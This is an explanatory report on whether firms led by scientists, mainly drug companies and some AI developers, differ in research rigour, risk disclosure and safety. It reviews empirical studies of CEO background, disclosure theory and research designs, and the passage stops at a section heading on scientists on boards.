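# Does scientific leadership change how technology firms handle risk and disclosure?

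## What counts as scientific leadership, and why might it matter?

A technology firm has scientific leadership when people with a background in research or medicine founded it, run it or sit on its board. Many biotechnology firms grow out of university laboratories and have such founders, and researchers also head some companies that develop artificial intelligence. Admirers say that habits from the laboratory lead these people to take more care over evidence, speak more openly about danger and act sooner on safety. But candour can cost a company money. The drug industry is the best place to test the admirers' claim, because the law has long required drug firms to leave public records of their trials, recalls and business risks.

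Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a prominent version of the claim in January 2026, in an interview with the editor-in-chief of The Wall Street Journal during the World Economic Forum in Davos (transcript in Chiang, *Read With Me*; also mentioned in Axios, *Trump, AI at Davos*, 2026). He said that people with a scientific background, naming himself and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, lead some AI companies, and that entrepreneurs of the social media generation lead others. He described "a long tradition of scientists thinking about the effects of the technology they build" and not ducking responsibility for it. In his account, scientists set out to create something for the world, so they worry when it can go wrong. He said social media entrepreneurs had different motives, were selected differently, and dealt with consumers in a way that "you might say manipulated"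 them.

Amodei offered no data, and he has an interest in the answer, since his company competes with firms run by the social media entrepreneurs he contrasted with scientists. He was also talking about attitudes, which outsiders can hardly observe, rather than conduct, which is easier to check. Earlier in the same interview he gave a different reason for Anthropic's care. It sells to businesses, so it has little need to maximise the time people spend with its products, and he thought it easier to choose such a business model than to fight one's own incentives. If that is the real reason, a social media entrepreneur with the same customers might behave in much the same way. The two groups also overlap, since Hassabis founded a video game studio before he took his doctorate in neuroscience.

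### Who is a scientist leader?

A scientist leader, in the broad sense, is a founder, chief executive or director who trained or worked as a researcher or physician. A scientist-led firm has such a person as chief executive. Hardly any study uses exactly these definitions. Researchers need information they can look up for hundreds of people, so they settle for a doctorate, a medical degree, publications, a patent or a past university post, each of which identifies a somewhat different group.

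Whether an executive counts as a scientific leader depends on the definition a study uses. Vasant Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, holds a medical degree from Harvard, a master's degree in public policy and a bachelor's degree in biological sciences, according to Novartis' *Vasant Narasimhan*. He is also a scientist leader at Anthropic, where he sits on the board. A study that counts physicians would include him, but one that counts research doctorates would not. The reverse is true of Henry McKinnell, who ran Pfizer in 2000 and whose doctorate was in business administration, according to Xconomy's *Are Some Degrees Better than Others for Big Pharma Leaders?* Genentech promoted Art Levinson from head of research to chief executive in 1995. He was an early employee and not a founder, according to In Vivo's *Biotech CEOs*, so a study of scientific founders would miss one of the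 best-known scientists to run a drug company.

These differences can change a study's result. *CEO's Education Level and Investments in R&D* (Khmeleva, 2023) tested whether chief executives' education was associated with higher research spending relative to revenue at 261 listed drug and biotechnology firms in 23 countries between 1999 and 2018. A yes-or-no variable for any doctorate had a weak positive association, with a coefficient of 0.06 on a logarithmic scale. Splitting the doctorates by field showed that this association came mostly from those in science or medicine, which had a coefficient of 0.20. The rest, in business or an unstated field, had a coefficient of 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. When Khmeleva compared each firm only with itself over time, she could no longer distinguish either coefficient from zero, as one would expect if firms that already spend heavily on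 research tend to hire scientists.

An inventor CEO, a chief executive named as an inventor on at least one patent, has contributed to a technology but may be an engineer with no research degree who has never published a paper. A past academic post is closer to what Amodei seems to have had in mind, because people learn the customs of open science at universities. But this measure can be too broad. *Government innovation subsidy, executives' academic capital and innovation quality*, a study of Chinese drug companies, recorded the subject of each executive's degree and whether the person had worked in an academic or research institution. The executives ranged from the chairman to the chief accountant, so the employment measure alone would include a former accounting lecturer.

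Whether a firm counts as scientifically led depends as much on which post is examined as on which credential. *A systematic analysis of biotech startups that went public* (2022) examined 60 biotechnology firms that went public in the first half of 2021. Only 3% of their chief executives, about two people, had come to the job straight from academia, yet the most common previous job among the founders was a senior position in an academic laboratory. *Are Biotechnology Startups Different?* (2018) gives part of the reason, which is that professors seldom leave their university posts and more often advise the firm than manage it. The same firm can therefore count as scientifically led if we look at its founders but not if we look at its chief executive. Looking at heads of research would not distinguish between large drug companies, since Krueger and Rajdev (2017), in *Enhancing scientific acumen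 in the pharma boardroom*, found that all 25 of the top drug companies they examined had a research head on the executive committee.

### How common are scientists at the top?

Scientists have long been a minority among the chief executives of large drug companies. In 2013, Stewart Lyman, a consultant and former scientist at the biotechnology firm Immunex, published a table in Xconomy showing who headed a dozen large drug companies at the start of each decade from 1980 to 2010, along with their highest degrees. He wanted to test a complaint then circulating in the industry. Bernard Munos, another consultant, had suggested that drug companies were inventing less partly because scientists no longer ran them.

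The counts below exclude Amgen, a biotechnology firm that Lyman added for comparison, and anyone whose degree he could not find. They also correct his entry for Merck in 1990, which lists John Horan, a lawyer, as the company's head. Roy Vagelos, a physician and biochemist, had taken over in 1985.

| Year | Chief executives with a known degree | Doctorate in science or medicine | Any degree in science, medicine or engineering |
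|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 1990 | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| 2000 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| 2010 | 12 | 1 | 5 |

Even the last column, which counts a degree in forestry, never reaches half. Lyman concluded that there had been no golden age of scientist chief executives. He attributed this to many of these companies having been conglomerates. American Cyanamid, which developed the antibiotic tetracycline, also sold Formica countertops and Old Spice aftershave, and a board hiring someone to run all of that had good reason to prefer a business degree. The sample is small, and four snapshots miss anyone whose tenure fell between them, so the rise and fall in the third column may not reflect a real trend.

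Krueger and Rajdev, who worked for the executive search firm Russell Reynolds, later reported that non-scientists held more than 70% of chief executive posts at the top global drug companies and that 80% of the chief executives had no experience of research and development in the industry. Pharmafile's *The case for leaders with scientific acumen in pharma* (2016) had already printed nearly the same figures. A search firm makes money by placing executives and directors, and both articles argue for appointing more scientists, but the 70% figure is broadly consistent with Lyman's table. McKinsey's *Physician perspectives on scaling impact from the CEO seat* reports that physicians make up 15% of chief executives in the top US healthcare and life sciences organisations, a much wider field than drug companies.

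The share is higher in Khmeleva's sample, which extends well beyond the largest firms. Chief executives with a doctorate in science or medicine account for about 31% of her yearly observations, and including those with only a bachelor's or master's degree in a technical subject raises the figure to about 52%. Whether scientists run the drug industry therefore depends on which firms and which degrees are counted. Because scientists more often lead smaller, younger firms, a study that compares scientist-led drug firms with the rest will often also be comparing small, young firms with bigger, older ones. In Vivo notes that founders do not usually stay in charge as a biotechnology firm matures, and treats people such as Josh Boger, who founded Vertex and ran it for twenty years, as exceptions.

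Directors are harder to count consistently. Krueger and Rajdev found that 25% of directors at the top companies had some research and development experience when they joined the board, and that only about a third of those had gained it inside the drug industry. Mooney, Krueger and Lajoie (2024), writing for the same search firm in *The Biopharmaceutical Board Evolution*, counted a broader group, directors with a scientific background or experience in the drug sector. At companies worth more than $50 billion on average, they put the share at 37% in 2015 and 40% in 2023. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* cites a narrower measure, finding that 19 of 47 drug companies had a director who also held a leadership post at a US academic medical centre. The article regards this tie as a problem. Such a director may bring scientific standards into the company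 or promote the company's interests at the medical centre.

### Four theories and what they predict

Chief executives can affect how a firm handles risk and disclosure only if they have some say over them. In *Why CEOs need advanced education and training for optimizing decisions*, Kramer, Bode and Bass (2024) argue that chief executives of drug companies have a great deal of say, because they and the executive board decide which projects start, continue and stop. These executives usually come from marketing, business or finance. The article argues for training them in drug development but does not test whether scientists make better decisions.

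Research on the question usually starts from upper echelons theory, which Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason set out in 1984. The theory holds that executives face far more information than they can absorb. Their experience and values determine where they look, what they notice and how they interpret it, and this filtering affects the firm's decisions. Because nobody can observe the filtering directly, Hambrick and Mason proposed using observable facts such as age, education and career as proxies, which is why so many studies use executives' degrees. At a drug firm, the theory implies that a chief executive who once ran experiments will look harder at the trial data, and will see a weak result or an odd cluster of side effects where a former head of sales sees a delay. Strictly, though, the theory predicts only that an executive's background affects the firm's decisions. Predicting that scientists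 will be more open also requires an account of what scientific training teaches.

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science. Findings belong to everyone, so secrecy is an offence ("communism"). Scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it (universalism). They are supposed to put knowledge ahead of private gain (disinterestedness) and to withhold belief until the evidence is in (organised scepticism). A leader who followed these norms would publish a failed trial as readily as a successful one and would tell investors plainly what might go wrong. Merton's account is close to Amodei's tradition of responsibility and has the same weak point. Merton thought scientists behaved well because other scientists checked their work and could ruin their reputations, not because they were unusually honest. A professor who becomes a chief executive answers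 to a board and shareholders, and may face much less of that scrutiny from other scientists.

The third theory suggests the opposite. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) concerns a manager who knows something about the firm's value and can disclose or withhold it. If disclosure cost nothing, investors would assume that a silent firm had worse news than average, so every firm with better news than investors assumed would disclose it. The average among the remaining silent firms would then drop, and more would disclose, until hardly any stayed silent. Verrecchia added a proprietary cost, which is the firm's loss when rivals learn from its disclosures.

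A simplified version shows what the cost does. Suppose a firm's value *v* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and disclosure costs *c*. A firm that discloses is then worth *v* − *c*. If all firms below some threshold *v\** stay silent, investors value each of them at the average of the group, *v\**/2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

*v\** − *c* = *v\**/2, which gives *v\** = 2*c*.

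If disclosure costs 0.1, the bottom fifth of firms stay silent, and if it costs 0.2, the bottom two-fifths do. Investors cannot tell which silent firms have very bad news and which have middling news that was not worth the cost of disclosing.

Verrecchia's model does not deal with scientists, but it can be extended to them. If a leader who understands the technology can see how a competitor would use news of a failed trial or a description of a manufacturing fault, that leader would set *c*, the cost of disclosure, higher than a lay executive would, and so disclose less. The extension could fail, because someone who understands the science may also recognise that a particular disclosure would not help competitors, while a cautious lawyer in the same job would withhold it just in case. Kramer and colleagues do describe an industry in which firms keep the reasons for a success confidential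 and obscure the reasons for a failure, although they attribute this to concern for the firm's image and share price as well as to secrecy.

Scientists may also grow attached to their own ideas. The geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned in 1890 that a researcher who has produced a theory develops a parent's affection for it and starts to look for facts that suit it. In 1974 Ian Mitroff published interviews with 42 scientists who had studied the Apollo moon rocks. Contrary to Merton's ideal, many thought stubborn commitment to one's own hypothesis was normal in science and even useful, because a good idea needs somebody to defend it through its early failures. If scientists who lead drug firms behave the same way, they will show excess commitment, continuing projects further than the evidence justifies. Management consultants have long complained that scientists in charge of companies care more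 about whether an idea is interesting than whether anyone will buy it, a view that BioSpace's *PhD Biopharma CEOs* reports with some scepticism.

The theories apply to different kinds of leaders. Attachment should be strongest in a founder or inventor CEO whose own discovery is being tested, and there is little reason to expect it in a physician the board hired last year. Merton's norms should have the most influence on someone who spent years at a university. The proprietary cost theory depends on the leader knowing the particular technology, and a patent in the field is better evidence of that than a degree. A finding about inventors is therefore weak evidence about former professors.

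### The records that can test them

Drug companies test a new medicine in three main phases before they ask for approval. Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen volunteers, often healthy ones, and looks for a safe dose. Phase 2 gives the drug to as many as several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. Phase 3 typically enrols hundreds or thousands and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Research rigour, meaning how well a study guards against a false result, matters at every phase. Investigators can assign patients to treatments by chance, keep patients and doctors from knowing who received what, enrol enough people and choose in advance which outcomes to measure. The decision to move from phase 2 to phase 3 is the natural place to look for attachment, because phase 3 costs the most and the company has to decide with incomplete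 evidence.

Merton's norms bear most directly on trial reporting, which means posting a trial's results on a public registry or in a journal whatever the outcome. The main US registry is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the National Library of Medicine opened in 2000. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required registration of most US-regulated drug and device trials beyond the earliest phase. It also required the company or university responsible to post summary results, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Sponsors may delay posting while a product awaits its first approval, and a rule that took effect in 2017 extended the duty to post results to products that never win approval. The law makes timely posting a slightly weaker test of a leader's openness, because a firm may post on time out of conviction or simply because it has a competent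 compliance office. Voluntary reporting, or reporting from before the law applied, is better evidence about the leader.

Recall records are the source to use for safety after a product reaches the market. A company usually starts a recall itself, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then classifies it by how dangerous the product is. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III covers faults that are unlikely to hurt anyone, such as a minor labelling error. Time-to-recall, the number of days between a firm learning of a defect and starting a recall, is the closest thing to a direct measure of acting sooner on safety. Its interpretation depends on the recall's class, because a month's delay is far more serious for a contaminated injection than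 for a misprinted label.

Proprietary cost is easiest to see in risk disclosure, which is what a firm tells investors, regulators or the public about ways its product or business could cause harm or fail. Companies that sell shares to the US public include a section on risk factors in the prospectus, and since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required one in the annual reports of most listed companies. A drug firm typically warns that its trials may fail, regulators may refuse approval or patients may sue. Managers have wide discretion over how specific to be. They also have a legal reason to include many warnings, because a 1995 US law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful cautionary statements. Lawyers draft much of the text with that protection in mind, so a long list of risks is poor evidence that a chief executive is candid.

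## How can a study separate the leader from the company?

Scientists tend to run young drug companies, which often have only one product and differ from large companies in money, staff and pressure. A small firm may have nobody whose main job is posting trial results, and it may go out of business if its one drug fails. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Firms that had never successfully developed a drug were more likely than established firms to move one from phase 1 to phase 2, yet their phase 2 results were much less promising. Guedj and Scharfstein think that managers of one-product firms are reluctant to give up their only viable drug. If scientists ran most of those firms, a simple comparison of scientist-led firms with others would make this reluctance look like a trait of scientists.

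Suppose, for example, that scientists lead 60 of 100 early-stage firms and 20 of 100 mature firms. Each firm has one trial to report. 40% of early-stage firms and 10% of mature firms report late, whether or not a scientist leads them.

| | Scientist-led firms | Of which late | Other firms | Of which late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 60 | 24 (40%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Mature | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
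| All | 80 | 26 (32.5%) | 120 | 24 (20%) |

In each row above the bottom one, scientist-led firms report trials as well as other firms do. They look worse in the bottom row because three-quarters of them are early-stage, against a third of the others. This matching of certain leaders to certain firms is called selection. The firm's stage is a confounder, meaning something that distorts the comparison between leaders because it is connected with both the leader and the outcome.

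Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose scientist leaders cut late reporting to 30% in early-stage firms and 5% in mature ones. Scientist-led firms would still report late 23.75% of the time overall, against 20% for other firms, despite doing better at both stages.

### Study designs, from weakest to strongest

The weakest common design is a cross-section with controls. It compares different firms over the same period and uses a regression to adjust for recorded differences, such as age, size and number of products. In the invented example, controlling for stage would remove the whole gap. Real firms also have unrecorded differences, such as how competent the compliance office is, and controls cannot adjust for those.

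In a matching study, researchers pair each scientist-led firm with a similar firm under another kind of leader and drop firms that have no close counterpart. They then don't have to rely on a formula to estimate how a start-up with 20 employees would behave if it were a company like Pfizer. But they can match firms only on characteristics they have recorded, so unrecorded differences can still bias the comparison, as they can when researchers use controls.

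A study with firm fixed effects compares each firm only with itself in other years. This removes the influence of everything about the firm that stays the same, measured or not, such as the disease it works on or habits that date from its founding. Khmeleva's association between scientific doctorates and research spending faded when she did this. That result is hard to interpret because chief executives seldom earn a new degree in office, so the estimate depends on the firms that replaced one type of leader with another, and there may be few of them. Fixed effects also don't remove the influence of things that change over time. In the invented example, late reporting falls from 40% to 10% as an early-stage firm matures. If a scientist founder hands over to a professional manager at the same time, the estimate wrongly includes that drop as an effect of the new manager.

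In the turnover design, researchers follow a firm before and after its chief executive changes and compare it with similar firms that kept the same type of leader. If the two groups were already diverging before the change, the new leader probably did not cause the whole difference. This check cannot detect a plan that the board has not yet acted on. For example, a board that has decided to improve its trial reporting may hire a scientist to do it. Reporting then improves after the scientist arrives, but it might have improved just as much if the board had hired a diligent lawyer as chief executive instead.

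Boards do seem to choose leaders this way. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, compared changes of chief executive that boards chose with departures they did not choose. Firms' policies shifted by unusually large amounts after the chosen changes, but varied no more than usual after the others. The shifts were also larger where the board probably had more candidates to pick from. Fee and colleagues take this as a sign that leaders have styles that affect the firm, and that boards anticipate this effect when choosing them. Their summary of an earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (posted by Small, 2011), covered 8,615 firms between 1990 and 2007. It reported no significant unusual change in growth, investment, debt or profitability after departures caused by death, poor health or, in some analyses, ordinary retirement.

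Researchers often run several designs on the same data. In *CEO Characteristic and Corporate Disclosure*, Nguyen treated chief executives' gifts of their own shares to charity as a sign of altruism, and tested whether altruistic leaders run firms with less accounting fraud. With controls, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of donations was associated with about a 41% lower probability of fraud. When Nguyen looked only at firms that had switched between more and less altruistic leaders, and used firm fixed effects, the probability of fraud was 2.6% lower under altruistic leaders. The two figures use different measures of altruism, so the drop between them is not an exact measure of selection. Nguyen also matched firms that gained an altruistic leader with firms that never had one, and again found less manipulation of earnings, but acknowledged that a new chief executive brings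 other traits that the study could not control for.

The strongest design uses changes of chief executive forced by death or illness, because the board did not choose the timing. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023) found 449 deaths of chief executives at listed US companies between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them sudden, and analysed the sudden deaths separately. When a chief executive dies after an illness, the firm may already have missed opportunities, and the longer the illness lasts, the more the chief executive's staying in office reflects a choice.

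Even after a leader dies suddenly, the board picks the successor, and the firm goes through an upheaval unrelated to anyone's training. A study can account for the upheaval by comparing forced departures with one another. Islam and Zein (2018) did this in *Inventor CEOs* by comparing firms that lost an inventor CEO with firms that lost another kind of leader.

Studying a chief executive's temporary illness avoids the problem of the successor, because the same person comes back. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) studied hospital stays using data on nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish firms, according to INSEAD (2020). Chief executives had a significant effect on profitability and investment, while hospital stays by other senior executives did not have similar effects. This is good evidence that firms depend on their chief executives, but it is less useful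 for comparing types of leader, because a scientist who spends a few weeks in hospital has already shaped the firm.

Sudden deaths are also rare, with the 152 amounting to fewer than five a year across all listed US companies. Only some of those companies make drugs, and fewer still would have replaced a scientist with someone from a different background. Researchers studying scientist leaders in the drug industry will therefore mostly have to use the weaker designs.

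### What else might "scientist" stand for?

A forced turnover lets a study separate the leader's effect from the company's, but it does not isolate the effect of the leader's scientific training. A chief executive with a doctorate may also be the founder, own a large stake or be younger than most. Any of these could affect how the firm handles risk.

The effect of having a founder in charge can easily be mistaken for an effect of scientific leadership. *Founder CEOs and innovation* (2020) examined sudden deaths at listed US firms between 1979 and 2002. Replacing a founder with a professional chief executive was associated with a 43.8% fall in patents weighted by later citations, even after controlling for research spending. Fitzgerald (2022), in *'Til death do us part*, also used deaths and illnesses, and found a 10% fall in the innovation that firms generated internally. If most of the founders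 in such a sample were scientists, a study that recorded only their degrees would attribute the difference to science.

A chief executive's age also matters, at least to investors. Jenter and colleagues found that in the four days around a chief executive's sudden death, share prices fell by an average of 3.4% relative to what the market would predict if the executive was under about 59, and rose by 4.4% on the same measure if he or she was over 65. Owning shares could make a chief executive more or less cautious, since an owner loses more than a salaried manager if a product harms people and the firm collapses, but also gains more from keeping a doubtful product on sale.

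Prior beliefs about risk are the hardest confounder to control for, because no database records them. Someone who already thinks a technology is dangerous may study it for that reason and later start a company in the hope of developing it more carefully. That person's caution came before the scientific training, so hiring a scientist without those beliefs might not make a company more careful.

One remedy is to compare leaders of the same kind, as Bostan and Mian (2019) did in *Inventor Chief Executive Officers and Firm Innovation* when they repeated their analysis of inventors among founders only. But controlling for founder status answers a narrower question. Some people become founders because of a discovery they made as scientists, so removing the influence of founding also removes part of the influence of their science. That part doesn't matter to a board choosing between two outside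 candidates, but it may matter to an investor choosing between two start-ups.

### Why small samples miss real effects

Serious safety events are rare, which makes them hard to study even with a good design. Suppose 5% of firms have one during the study period, and having a scientist in charge halves that risk to 2.5%. In the earlier example, we would then expect two events among the 80 scientist-led firms and six among the 120 others. There is about a one in seven chance that the scientist-led firms would have four or more, which would put their observed rate at or above the others' true rate of 5%. A standard significance test would detect the difference less than one time in five. To detect it four times out of five, a study would need about 900 firms of each kind. The problem is far worse for frontier AI developers, because there are only a few of them.

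A study can get more information from each recall by measuring time-to-recall instead of counting recalls. But then it includes only firms that had a recall, so it leaves out leaders who prevented defects.

Large effects can also cancel out, leaving an average near zero. Earlier studies of chief executives' sudden deaths often covered only a few dozen cases, and most found average share price reactions close to zero. Jenter and colleagues also found a small average in their larger sample, but the price fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. The effects of scientist leaders could cancel out in the same way if the norms of science make some of them more open and attachment to their own discoveries makes others less open.

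### How much do chief executives matter at all?

Researchers disagree about how much chief executives influence their firms. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked top managers who moved between companies and concluded that managers have recognisable styles that help explain differences in how firms invest, borrow and organise themselves. Later work has weakened that conclusion. Fee and colleagues found evidence that managers do not carry their styles from one employer to the next, and argued that the standard statistical test for style is unsuitable. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's results and mostly got weaker ones. When they randomly assigned managers to firms where the managers had never worked, they generally found "styles" as strong as those in the real data, so much of the apparent effect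 may come from the statistical method.

Researchers also disagree about how much chief executives affect profits. They measure how much of the variation in firms' return on assets, which is profit relative to what the firm owns, can be explained by the year, the industry, the firm and finally the chief executive. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, put the usual estimate of the chief executive's share at around 15%. They were responding to Markus Fitza, who in 2014 replaced the real profits with random numbers and still found that chief executives "explained" 13.3% of the variation.

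This happens because a chief executive who serves four years gets the average of four random numbers, which will rarely equal the firm's overall average, and the method attributes the difference to that person. Quigley and Graffin's data covered 20,348 yearly observations of 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms, or 2,228 more leaders than firms. Chance alone should therefore give chief executives about 2,228/20,348 of the variation, or 11%, which is what they found with random numbers. They argued that better methods remove this problem.

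| Method | Share credited to chief executives, real profits | Share credited to chief executives, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's original analysis | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin's repeat of it | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| The repeat, adjusted for the number of chief executives | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of chief executives is almost indistinguishable from luck, whatever the method. The random numbers in the table are independent from year to year, whereas a real firm's good luck tends to last and can coincide with one person's tenure. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, had introduced a technique that produced a much larger effect than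 the usual methods, and Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The "CEO in context" technique revisited*, generally confirmed it in a bigger sample. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, included the persistence of performance in their model. They concluded that recent findings of a much larger effect are spurious and that the claim of almost no effect is also unwarranted.

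Two more recent studies address this problem through prediction. Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, tested whether knowing who ran a firm helps a model predict results it was not trained on. Across 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives, it helped little. *Contextualized CEO Effect* reports that including the text of executives' biographies raises the share of variation a model can predict by 3.54 percentage points, and by more in heavily regulated industries. That is encouraging for research on drug companies, but biographies may improve predictions because they contain clues about the sort of firm that hires such people.

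*CEOs and Firm Performance* (Koren, Orban and colleagues, 2025) used data on all Hungarian firms from 1992 to 2022 to compare real changes of chief executive with fake ones assigned at random to firms with stable leadership. A better replacement raised performance by 3%, and a worse one lowered it by 2%. This seems the most convincing of the estimates, because the fake changes show how much apparent difference chance alone produces. It suggests that chief executives have a real but modest effect on performance.

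Most of this research is about profits, which a chief executive can only partly control. Chief executives have more control over whether a company posts a trial's results, so they could matter more there, although the law also limits their choice. Research on public hospitals comes closer to safety, and its findings are mixed. *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* found little evidence that chief executives of English hospitals affect what their hospitals do, including clinical outcomes. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) found that competitive recruitment and better pay for hospital chief executives in Chile reduced deaths by 8%. The reform replaced doctors who had no management training with people who had studied management. Because it changed pay and recruitment at the same time, the result does not show that a medical background made the earlier chief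 executives worse at the job.

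## Do scientist-led firms do more rigorous research?

Most studies of scientist leaders count a firm's patents to measure how much research it does, and count the later patents that cite them to measure that research's influence. Firms run by inventors or by people with doctorates usually score higher on both counts, but neither count measures rigour, which is how well the research guards against false results. A company could run forty small experiments a year without a control group, patent whatever looked promising, and still see its rivals cite the patents for a decade.

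### Inventors in charge

Islam and Zein studied 543 high-technology companies in the S&P 1500, an index of listed US firms, between 1992 and 2008. The companies worked in fields such as computers, software and medical instruments. The sample included 150 inventor CEOs and excluded drug companies. Islam and Zein calculated that firms with an inventor CEO applied for 35.3% more patents in the following year than comparable firms did, and that those patents drew 40.4% more citations.

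Those percentages come from an unusual conversion. The coefficient for patents is 0.485 on a logarithmic scale, which most economists would read as an increase of about 62%, because *e*^0.485 is about 1.62. Islam and Zein instead divided 0.62 by the average of the logged variable. The direction of the result is clear, but its size is less certain than percentages reported to one decimal place suggest.

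In the same analysis, Islam and Zein also recorded whether each chief executive had a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Once they controlled for whether the person was an inventor, the doctorate had no distinguishable association with the number of patents or citations. In this sample, being an inventor predicted these outcomes better than having a doctorate did. However, the analysis may not separate the two traits well, because inventor CEOs were more than three times as likely to have such a doctorate.

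To get closer to cause and effect, Islam and Zein compared 15 firms that replaced an inventor CEO with someone who had no patents to 26 similar firms that replaced one non-inventor with another. Converted from logarithms, their estimates imply that patenting fell by about 12% at the firms that lost an inventor CEO and rose by about 36% at the comparison firms. The fall was concentrated in the technologies the departing CEO had worked on, while patenting in the same firms' other technologies hardly changed. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because a general upheaval after a change of CEO should have affected all of a firm's technologies.

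Still, 15 firms is a small sample, and not all the departures were sudden. Islam and Zein counted a departure as unrelated to the firm's innovation if the executive left because of ill health, or if the firm had announced an unforced departure at least six months ahead. Six months gives a board enough time to choose a successor who suits a new strategy. In their summary of the published version, they reply that firms replacing an inventor with a non-inventor tended to have few candidates to choose from. They also found no similar decline when they ran the test on earlier years in which nobody had left.

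The published version changed some of the numbers. The working paper found that firms produced 22% more patents in technologies their inventor CEO knew first-hand, each worth about $549,000 more than the firm's other patents. The later summary gives 36% and $10.6 million. The direction of the results did not change, but the dollar figure grew about nineteenfold between versions, so it is not reliable.

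### Doctorates and research careers

*The Exploratory Mindset and Corporate Innovation* (He and Hirshleifer, 2020) examined chief executives with doctorates. Their firms spent more on research and produced more novel patents that drew on a wider range of technologies. The firms also managed their reported earnings less, which is a kind of honesty, though in accounting rather than in research. The study found that firms that hire such executives tend to be research-intensive and doing badly financially, so selection is a serious concern.

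In the *Internet Appendix for "The Exploratory Mindset and Corporate Innovation"*, He and Hirshleifer used several methods to address selection, with data on US companies outside finance and utilities from 1992 to 2009. They matched 51 firms that hired a chief executive with a doctorate to 238 similar firms that hired one without. The first group applied for about 68% more patents. They also compared changes in a firm's patenting with changes in its leadership. In that analysis, gaining a chief executive with a doctorate was associated with an increase of only about 15% the next year. Selection may explain some of the gap between these estimates, and so may timing, because a new leader's research programme can take years to produce anything to patent.

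Another test used state laws that strengthened the poison pill, a defence that makes a hostile takeover very expensive. These laws gave chief executives more freedom from shareholders who wanted quick results. Three years after a state passed such a law, patenting was about 70% higher at firms led by someone with a doctorate, after accounting for the law's effect on other firms. Before the laws, the difference was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Leaders with doctorates seem to have used their new freedom to do more research.

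Doctorates in science or engineering were associated with more patents than other doctorates. A medical doctorate made no detectable difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to help much in judging physicians who run drug companies.

*CEO research orientation, organizational context, and innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (van de Wal, Boone and colleagues, 2019) studied 109 chief executives of 87 US drug firms between 2001 and 2013. It defined research-oriented leaders as those with both the ability and the motivation for science and technology, which captures attitude more directly than a degree does. Such leaders improved their firms' innovation outcomes, but the effect depended strongly on how much discretion the organisation gave them, which fits the poison pill result.

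Results are similar for leaders who once held an academic post. Jiang, Li and colleagues found in *Academic CEOs and corporate innovation* that patenting rose gradually after a former academic took over and dropped after that person left, mainly in industries that depend on innovation.

Evidence from takeovers is mixed on whether research training makes people better judges of technology. Islam and Zein found that when a firm led by an inventor announced an acquisition, its shares did about 1.2 percentage points better over five days than other acquirers' shares. The advantage was 2.7 points when the target was a private company with patents, the kind that outsiders find hardest to value. In a similar three-day test of leaders with doctorates, He and Hirshleifer found the reverse. Shares in firms with these leaders did about 0.7 points worse than other acquirers' shares, and 1.2 points worse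 if the acquirer spent heavily on research. Investors' first reactions can be wrong, but the opposite results suggest that inventors and people with doctorates should not be treated as the same group.

A doctorate may also indicate habits that have little to do with scientific research. Urquhart (2021), in *PhD CEOs and firm performance*, found that chief executives with doctorates raised their firms' performance by about 3%, and attributed this to tighter cost control and better cash management.

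### New ideas or better versions of old ones?

Studies disagree about what kind of research inventors encourage. Mays Business School's *The Innovation Paradox* describes work by Joseph Harrison, Steven Boivie and two colleagues on S&P 1500 companies from 1994 to 2010. They distinguished exploitative innovation, which refines technology a firm already has, from exploratory innovation, which takes the firm into new areas. Inventor CEOs who kept patenting in office led their firms to favour exploitative innovation, with a 15% higher proportion of exploitative innovations compared to exploratory ones. The effect was strongest among founders and CEOs promoted from within, and weaker where directors came from a variety of industries.

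Bostan and Mian reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their data, firms led by inventors searched more widely and had both more patents that were highly cited and more that nobody cited. They took this as a sign of tolerance for failure.

The studies may conflict partly because they counted different leaders. The Texas A&M result concerns leaders who still take part in inventing, while about half of the inventors in Islam and Zein's sample had stopped. The measures also differ, since a patent can refine a firm's existing technology and still become one of the most cited in its field. Islam and Zein also found that firms patent more in the areas their leader knows, which is consistent with some narrowing of the firm's interests.

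Inventor CEOs' longer tenure could also explain some of their attachment to familiar technology. *Effects of CEO duality and tenure on innovation*, a study of 81 US drug companies, found that the share of exploitative innovation, which builds on what a firm already knows, rises the longer a chief executive stays. In Islam and Zein's data, inventor CEOs had been in the job for an average of 12 years, against 8 for the others.

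### Scientists on the board

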